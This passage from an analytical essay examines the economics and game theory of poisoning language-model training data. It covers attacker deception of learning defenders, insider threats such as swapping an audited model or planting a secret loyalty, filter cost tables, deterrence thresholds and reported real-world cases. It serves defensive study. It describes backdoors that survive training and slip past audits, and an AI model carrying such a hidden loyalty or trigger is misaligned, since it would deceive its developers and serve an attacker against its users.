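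### When the developer learns from past attacks

The result by Birmpas and colleagues implies that an attacker can mislead a developer who studies past attacks to decide where to look. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) found in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that such deception can make the defender's learning worthless in security games.

Their smallest example has one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target. The attacker gains 3 from hitting A, 1 from hitting B and nothing if the target is guarded. A defender who knew these payoffs would guard A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. The attacker would then gain 0.75 on average, and the defender would lose 0.25.

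Now suppose the defender has to learn the attacker's preferences by watching, and the attacker acts as if both targets were worth 1. The defender divides the guard's time equally. The attacker hits A, gains 1.5 on average, and doubles the defender's loss to 0.5.

The defender would have divided the time equally even with no information. More generally, Gan and colleagues proved that in their model, one of the attacker's best options is always to mislead the defender into guarding against the worst possible attacker, a strategy that requires no knowledge of the real one.

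The defender can counter this by deciding in advance how to use what it learns. In the example, whenever an equal split looks best, the defender could guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker pretending to value both equally would then have to attack B, gaining about 0.5. This is less than the 0.75 it would gain by being honest, so it no longer has a reason to pretend. In randomly generated games, defenders using policies based on this principle did considerably better than those that ignored the manipulation.

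These games assume that the defender sees which target the attacker chose. A developer sees only the poison it finds, so its records can be misleading even when no attacker intends them to be. If its filters catch most poisoned code and no poisoned forum posts, it will conclude that attackers prefer code and may assign even more auditors to code. The developer can correct this by running its own trial attacks, if they cover every kind of source.

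### Three cases for a company facing an insider

How far a developer can regain the ability to move after the attacker depends on its wider security. Davidson describes three cases, mainly with insiders and sophisticated outside hackers in mind.

| Case | Records all training data | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
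| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

In Plan A, the company has a tamper-proof record of everything the model learned from. The company can filter the data before training and use the record to guide audits afterwards. Davidson thinks the defender has a strong advantage here.

Plan B puts the attacker in a much stronger position because the model may have learned from data that the company never saw. The company has to find the backdoor by examining only the model, possibly without knowing the trigger or the behavior it causes. Davidson expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run and would use it only while a company builds the systems for Plan A.

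Under Plan C, an attacker may not need to poison anything. They can fine-tune a copy of the model to serve them and swap it for the one that passed the audit. Davidson suspects this is the current situation at the leading companies. Better filters and audits can't stop the attacker, who acts after both.

The ranking follows from the order of moves, but it is a judgment rather than an experimental result, and Forethought labels the note as rough. Davidson worries most about an attack that puts a secret loyalty in a model capable enough to automate AI research, which could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Davidson thinks audits of today's models could probably catch a secret loyalty that needs no trigger, but that this may change as models get better at hiding things.

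Even Plan A leaves the trigger to the attacker. An insider could put it into the instructions a company gives every copy of its model, or into code the copies read while working. One copy might then pass it to others. The company can reduce this risk by controlling changes to those instructions as strictly as changes to the training data, but it can't control everything the model reads.

Davidson therefore proposes experiments in which the defender acts after the attacker has finished. The defender might train ten known triggers into the model and then train them out again, hoping that this also removes the attacker's unknown trigger. Alternatively, the defender might add a master trigger that overrides the others and include it in every prompt. Davidson doesn't report results for either idea. The sleeper agents' backdoors survived adversarial training, which is a reason for caution about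 the first.

The proposed experiments would also test defenses more severely than most studies do. The defenders would commit to their methods first, and the attackers would then try to beat them with increasing advantages, such as adding large amounts of data at any point in training, testing their attacks repeatedly against the defenses, and examining the model's internals midway through training. If the attackers won, the defenders could improve their techniques, and would get extra security measures only if that wasn't enough. This would show which measures the defenders need to win.

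A final round of training helps only if the attacker can't tamper with it. The data for that round should be in the record too, and the people who choose it should not be those who assembled the original corpus. The company also has to check that the model it deploys came out of that round, which it can do by comparing a hash of the weights each time it loads them.

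## What attack and defense cost, and who pays

Tamper-proof records and final rounds of clean training cost money, while poisoned documents cost almost nothing to write. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a language model could write text as long as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used for about $4. Placing the documents takes more effort, since an attacker posting comments might have to try 190,000 pages or more. An attacker can rehearse by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens for about $5,000, at the chip price assumed earlier. Joining a data supplier takes months of work and usually requires giving a real name.

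Uncertainty adds more to the attacker's costs than anything else. Banerjee and Aarne describe pretraining poisoning as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Suppose a campaign costs $10,000 per model and has a 10% chance of working. On average, the attacker then spends $100,000 and waits through ten models for each success.

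The developer's costs depend heavily on when it finds the poison. The table uses the earlier assumptions about chips and a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens.

| Developer's expense | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Scanning the corpus once with a small judge model | $86,000 |
| Deleting the 1% of clean text that a filter wrongly flags | 207 billion tokens |
| Running 10,000 audit prompts on a model with 100 billion parameters | Tens of dollars, plus staff |
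| Retraining that model from scratch | $26 million |

Retraining costs about 300 times as much as the scan, not counting the delay to the product. Audits need little computing but do need skilled people to choose the tests and interpret the results.

For a single attack, these figures support Hershkovitz's view that attackers spend little while defenders spend a lot. But one scan checks for every attacker's documents at once. If each attack costs $5,000, a scan that stops 18 of them costs less than those attacks combined. The developer also pays only once to design a filter, build a record of its data or write an audit tool, and can reuse it on later models.

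An attacker can also spread the cost of one poisoned page over many targets, because the page can enter the corpus of every developer that crawls it. Ten developers who each scan the same public archive would spend $860,000 in total, although one scan could serve them all. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a US center where AI developers and security agencies would exchange information about threats. A shared warning would save each company from having to discover the same attack separately. However, an attacker who learns to evade a shared filter can evade it everywhere it is used.

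### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how a contest changes as both sides invest more. One of their examples is a race to find flaws in software. The program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random. The defender independently finds D and fixes them, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. Until one side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is

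A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws in total, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. More spending by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they tend to find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who misses fewer of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

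*Why Information Security is Hard* describes the early part of this curve. In its example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds thousands, but probably not the attacker's. Anderson put the chance that the defender finds the attacker's bug at 10%, but the stated rates imply about 1%, which favors the attacker even more. Anderson also noted that a defender can avoid this disadvantage by removing a whole class of bugs with a single fix. A developer does something similar by stripping every comment section from its training corpus.

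Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. Fully covering a route must stop attacks through it, and the defender must eventually be able to cover every route. At lower spending, the attacker must be able to find a poorly covered route. Finally, the attack must succeed if it gets through at least one route, and fail otherwise.

Poisoners can certainly find poorly covered routes, and one is often enough. Whether developers can cover every route is much less clear. They might be able to for a small fine-tuning set that people can read in full, but the Phantom Transfer samples got past filters given a complete description of the attack. The software example assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the race, but new pages and new kinds of poison keep appearing on the web.

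Missile defense shows what happens when full coverage is impossible. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and a missile that gets through hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their missiles, D/A stays the same but the number of hits doubles, so more spending on both sides always favors the attacker.

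Filters have an advantage over interceptors because one filter checks every document, however many the attacker posts. Suppose each filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, costs $86,000 to run and errs independently of the others. The attacker needs 250 documents to get past the filters and pays one cent for each document posted.

| Filters | Developer pays | Documents the attacker must supply | Attacker pays |
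|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $86,000 | 2,500 | $25 |
| 3 | $258,000 | 250,000 | $2,500 |
| 5 | $430,000 | 25 million | $250,000 |
| 6 | $516,000 | 250 million | $2.5 million |

The attacker has a huge cost advantage against one filter but loses it once there are six. If each filter wrongly removes 1% of clean text, six of them remove about 6%, which a developer could probably accept. But if all six miss the same kind of poisoned text, the last five add cost and no protection. A developer therefore gains more from adding a filter that works on a different principle than from adding another like those already in use.

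Garfinkel and Dafoe treat first-mover advantage as a separate question, and their general model has only one round. Their results are about what each side gets for its money, so they neither confirm nor refute the argument based on the order of moves.

### How much security is worth buying

To judge whether a defense is worth its price, a developer also needs to consider the expected loss. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modeled a firm that chooses how much to spend on protecting a set of information by minimizing the sum of that spending and the remaining expected loss. They proved that, for two broad classes of function relating spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss without extra security. In those cases, a firm that expects to lose $10 million without extra security should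 spend at most about $3.7 million on it.

The reason is easiest to see when each extra dollar removes the same fraction k of the remaining risk, which is how one of their classes works for a given level of vulnerability. If E is the original expected loss and z is the spending, the firm minimizes

z + E × e^(−kz)

The minimum is where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Let m = kE, which is the expected loss that the first dollar removes. If m is above 1, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is

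z / E = ln(m) / m

The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is largest when m = e, where it equals 1/e. In the $10 million example, the firm then spends $3.68 million and still expects to lose $3.68 million. If security is more effective than that, the firm needs to spend less. With m = 100, it spends about $460,000 and cuts the expected loss to $100,000. If the first dollar spent on security saves less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

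In Gordon and Loeb's other class, each extra dollar removes a shrinking fraction of the remaining risk, and the limit still holds. It doesn't hold for every defense, because they assume that a firm can buy security in small increments with no new fixed costs. If a developer needs a $9 million recording system to prevent a $10 million expected loss, and half a system is useless, it should spend the $9 million.

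The model also leaves out investments that protect several things with related risks, such as a corpus scan, which protects every AI model trained on that corpus. And it treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although good defenses may deter attackers.

Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses. They assume a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about averages, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion both count as $10 million. Few people responsible for a $10 billion disaster would see the two risks as equal. No one knows the probability of a rare backdoor well enough to tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and that difference changes the spending limit tenfold.

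A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so the public bears the risk of any harm beyond that. If a company worth $2 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion in harm, its own expected loss is $2 million instead of $10 million, which would justify spending no more than about $740,000 on defense.

### Who bears the harm

Anderson argued that security tends to fail when the people able to protect a system are not the ones who suffer from its failure. His example was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there became careless. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

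People who use a poisoned model are in a similar position to those European customers. A company whose coding assistant inserts a security flaw may never connect the flaw to the assistant, let alone to a web page in its training data. Dataset curators are even further removed from the harm. They lose many harmless images when they use hash checks, and the people the checks would protect have no say in whether curators adopt them.

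*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) extends the earlier model to include harm to others, and finds that counting this harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected harm. Suppose a poisoned model is expected to cost its developer $10 million and everyone else $90 million. A developer who considers only its own loss would spend at most $3.7 million, while the best level for society could be as high as $36.8 million.

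Underinvestment by the developer can also change which side wins. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes a contest in which success depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The winner is the side whose cost per unit of effort is lower relative to what it stands to gain, even if that cost is higher than the other side's.

Suppose a unit of defense costs $1 million and a working system is worth $1 billion to the defender, a ratio of 0.1%. A unit of attack costs $10,000 and success is worth $1 million to the attacker, a ratio of 1%. The attacker gives up because its ratio is higher. If the developer bears only 5% of the harm, the system is worth $50 million to it and its ratio rises to 2%, even though the defense still costs 0.1% of the system's full value. The attacker then keeps trying, and the developer has to defend as hard as it can.

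Varian also considered defenses that depend on several parties. If security depends on their combined effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. If it depends on the weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio determines how secure everyone is.

Filtering resembles a combined-effort system when a web archive, a dataset curator and a developer all handle the same documents. Any of them can remove the poison, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The data suppliers used in post-training are closer to a weakest-link system, because an attacker can apply for work at whichever supplier vets its workers least carefully. Varian found that adding parties with different costs makes a combined-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A developer that hires another supplier should therefore check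 how that supplier vets its workers before trusting its data.

When security depends on combined effort, Varian recommends making the party that can prevent failure most cheaply liable for the harm to everyone else. When it depends on the weakest link, the law should set a standard of care and make any party that falls below it pay. Automatic compensation would work badly there, since a party that expects full compensation has no reason to do its share. A standard for training data might require checking hashes and keeping records of sources. But victims would still have to show that poisoning caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody can tell a planted bias from an ordinary one.

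Developers have some incentive to prevent poisoning, because a publicized backdoor would embarrass them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge this but doubt that market incentives will lead companies to fund enough research. By contrast, they say, companies readily invest in keeping a service online because every outage costs them revenue.

### When an attack stops paying

A defense can succeed without catching every attack if it makes attacks unprofitable. Let G be the attacker's gain, F the penalty for being caught, c the cost of trying and p the chance of being caught before the attack pays off. An attack is worthwhile if

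(1 − p)G − pF > c

The attack is therefore profitable only if p is below (G − c) / (G + F). With G = 100, F = 50 and c = 5, that threshold is 63%. The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Change | Detection rate that deters the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| The penalty doubles | 48% |
| There is no penalty | 95% |
| The developer identifies only one in ten attackers it detects | 90% |
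| The attack works only one time in ten | 8% |
| The gain is 10,000 | 99% |

Unreliable attacks are much easier to deter than reliable ones. A poisoner who can't test an attack on the developer's real training process may give up even when the filters are poor. A developer that detects poison but can't tell who planted it loses most of its deterrent.

Late detection also deters much less. If the attacker has already collected the gain, only the penalty can deter them, and even certain detection won't do so unless the penalty exceeds 95. A defense found two years later may clean up the next model without having deterred the attacker.

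Penalties vary greatly between attackers. Someone who posts text anonymously risks little. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders face prosecution, although they know of no US case that tests whether computer-fraud law covers employees who use their authorized access to subvert a model. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary criminals to have little interest in poisoning, because they can earn more from ransomware or stolen data. A criminal might bias a model's financial advice and trade on the result, but would have to predict how and when investors would react.

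Secret loyalties may be easier to deter than other backdoors, because each has a beneficiary. Auditors could test a model's attitude toward particular people and organizations. A list of senior officials and AI executives might have only a few dozen names, or perhaps a couple of thousand if it included every insider who can influence training. Even the longer list is tiny compared with the number of possible triggers. But the list may be incomplete, and a test that just mentions the right name could miss a loyalty that appears only in special circumstances.

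Loyalties are also likely to differ between companies' models, since few attackers could get inside every company. Models from several companies could then check one another's work, and a disagreement might expose the disloyal one. This is a good argument when the attacker is an insider, but a weaker one for web poisoning, because several companies may train on the same planted pages. Cross-checking would also fail if one company's models became so much better than the rest that no rival's models could check them.

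Finally, discovering a loyalty may expose whoever planted it. If that was an employee, the company can dismiss them and warn others, which makes a second attempt by that person much harder. But whoever the loyalty benefits may not have planted it, since an attacker could plant a crude loyalty to a rival and wait for auditors to find it. Investigators would therefore need access logs as well as evidence from the model's behavior.

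States are the hardest attackers to deter. They can recruit another insider, stay hidden in a network after a partial cleanup and protect their agents from prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne recognize that states fear diplomatic consequences and retaliation, but rank them as the most likely to attack. A state that expects an enormous strategic gain resembles the attacker in the last row of the table, whom only near-certain detection deters.

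### Attempts outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence of real attacks. Discussions of real cases often fail to distinguish three levels of evidence: that someone published poisoned material, that the material entered a training corpus, and that it changed a model.

| Case | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|
| Pravda network | Published content that could enter training data |
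| Poison Fountain | Pages stored in Common Crawl |
| Pliny the Liberator | A reported effect on DeepSeek R1 |
| Tay | A deployed chatbot that users' messages quickly changed |

The Pravda network is a Russian-linked influence operation. In the summary of the memorandum, Hershkovitz says it places manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later scrape it. This gives the network an opportunity to poison a model, and a motive is easy to imagine, but neither shows that it has poisoned one. Even if a chatbot repeats the network's claims, it may have found them in a live web search. To check for poisoning, testers would have to turn off search and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without the network's pages.

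Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found Poison Fountain's pages in Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that they changed a model. Poison Fountain's creators might still count it as a success if developers spend money keeping the pages out of their training data, so detection alone may not discourage them.

Pliny's text in code repositories is the clearest case of web poisoning that affected a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny coauthored, so the attacker is also a main source for the claim. Microsoft's Tay chatbot, one of Hershkovitz's four illustrative cases, changed in public in 2016. But its users influenced it directly through conversation, so it is weak evidence about whether poison can survive a modern training process.

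Hershkovitz's other two cases come from research. One involves manipulating Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, attacks that Carlini and colleagues never carried out. The other involves changing medical data used to predict doses of the drug warfarin.

This record could mean that few people have tried to poison training data, or that careful attackers have succeeded unnoticed. Incentives favor the first explanation for now. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage models until AI becomes more important to weapons and strategic competition. If they are right, the small number of past attacks is a poor guide to how many future attacks developers should expect.

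### Does publishing attacks help the defender?

Anthropic had reasons for publishing the 250-document result besides the order in which attackers and defenders move. It argued that publicity would prompt defenders to act and keep them from being surprised by attacks they had thought impossible. It also argued that attackers would learn less of practical use than defenders, and would still have to overcome post-training and any targeted defenses.

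*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for judging whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether a good solution exists, how many people will work on it and how hard it is to spread. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, since the maker can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, and tentatively conclude that publishing it harms security in a significant fraction of cases.

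Some attackers could have discovered the 250-document result themselves. Training the 72 models would cost about half a million dollars at the chip price assumed earlier, which is trivial for a state but too much for most hobbyists. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to people who can apply a finding but couldn't have made it. A hobbyist with many web accounts fits that description.

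Despite this finding, a hobbyist still has to get poisoned documents into the training data, as Anthropic says. But Anthropic also warns that needing only 250 documents makes the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers". Both statements can be true. Needing fewer documents doesn't help anyone get past a filter, but people who had assumed they would need millions may now try.

The result was a valuable warning to defenders because it contradicted the reassuring belief that larger corpora dilute poison. A fix would also be fairly easy to spread, because only a limited number of companies train large models and each can change its own pipeline. By contrast, Shevlane and Dafoe worry most about AI misuse that exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, because millions of people would have to change. But the companies that train models lack a dependable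 fix for poisoning, so publication helps mainly by encouraging people to develop one.

The case for publishing also depends on what is published. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that knowing about a defense can help an attacker evade it, and suggest that researchers can release general findings without releasing every tool. Developers can learn from the 250-document result that a small amount of poison matters, and the result does little to help attackers disguise it. The exact rules of a private filter would help an attacker far more.

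Timing is another argument for publication, because developers could then search their archives again knowing that a few hundred documents might be enough to poison a model. Future attackers can read the same paper before they write anything, so this benefit is greatest for data collected before publication and shrinks with each new crawl.
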